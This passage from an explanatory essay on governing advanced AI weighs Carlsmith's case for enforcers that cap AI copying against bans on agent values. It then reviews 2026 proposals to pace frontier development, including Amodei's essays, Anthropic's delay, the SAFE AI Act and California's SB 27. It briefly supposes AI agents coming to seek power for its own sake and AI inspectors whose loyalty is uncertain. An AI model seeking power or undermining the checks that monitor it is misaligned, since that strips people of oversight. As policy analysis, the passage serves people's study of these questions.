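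Carlsmith favours a good deal of this sort of restriction but finds it frightening. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy warned that they would overthrow him. An enforcer might have to suppress new kinds of agent before they had done anything wrong. Too little control could let competition eliminate whatever is good but inefficient, while too much could lead to tyranny, or to a stagnant and uniform society in which, as under a guild or a monopoly, nobody is free to try anything new. He points out that people who call for more control tend to picture the best version of it and may get a much worse one.

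He is also unsure whether such control is possible. Selection happens at many levels at once, and an enforcer might not be able to stop it at every level. The enforcer could also have internal conflicts. Agents that want power for some purpose may gradually start to want it for its own sake, and may compete better as a result. Growth-loving agents could therefore appear even if nobody set out to create them.

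A cap on copying needs a much less powerful enforcer than a ban on certain values. Inspectors could enforce the cap by counting copies, perhaps with the help of records from data centres. To enforce the ban, they would have to judge every agent's values, and a government able to do that could also use this power against its critics' agents. Caps on growth and copying therefore look safer than bans on values, although they would not remove the most dangerous agents. In a fully automated economy, most of the inspectors would also be AI systems, so even a cap would depend on their loyalty.

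### The pacing proposals of 2026

As of late 2026, people still run the AI companies, and governments can still order them to stop. Several proposals would slow AI development while that remains true.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The wait would preserve the most human leverage when AI was advancing fastest. If a company could otherwise produce such a model every month, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about four months, so the company would produce three a year instead of 12. If each model took two years anyway, the wait would make little difference.

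A pause would bind companies but not the AI systems they build, so it would not create a lasting commitment. When it ended, people would face a stronger AI with no commitments to them, unless they had used the time to develop a way to constrain it or monitor it reliably. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

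Anthropic has already voluntarily slowed down somewhat. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. A company can abandon a voluntary delay as soon as a rival catches up, but a law would at least remain in force if one company changed its mind. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei called for a slowdown.

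*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, a bill in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As outside monitors, the evaluators would help preserve human leverage by showing the government what new systems could do while it could still act, but they would not bind the systems to anything.

The draft would also let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But people can lose leverage without any immediate danger. A model that raised AI's independence from 0.8 to 0.9 might harm nobody that year, yet in the earlier bargaining example it would end people's chance of a good deal with an indifferent AI. The draft's power to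 limit how fast capabilities grow would address this problem better, although most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

A California bill, SB 27, would set limits sooner. From April 2027, it would cap the percentage of computing power that very large developers could use for frontier AI research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It would also stop them from using a new model to automate that research for a set period. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors on it.

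Both measures would give people more time to halt the transition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the government would decide how the limits change over time. It could tighten them if AI advanced faster than expected. But a government that relied on AI companies for most of its revenue could loosen them a little each year without repealing the law.
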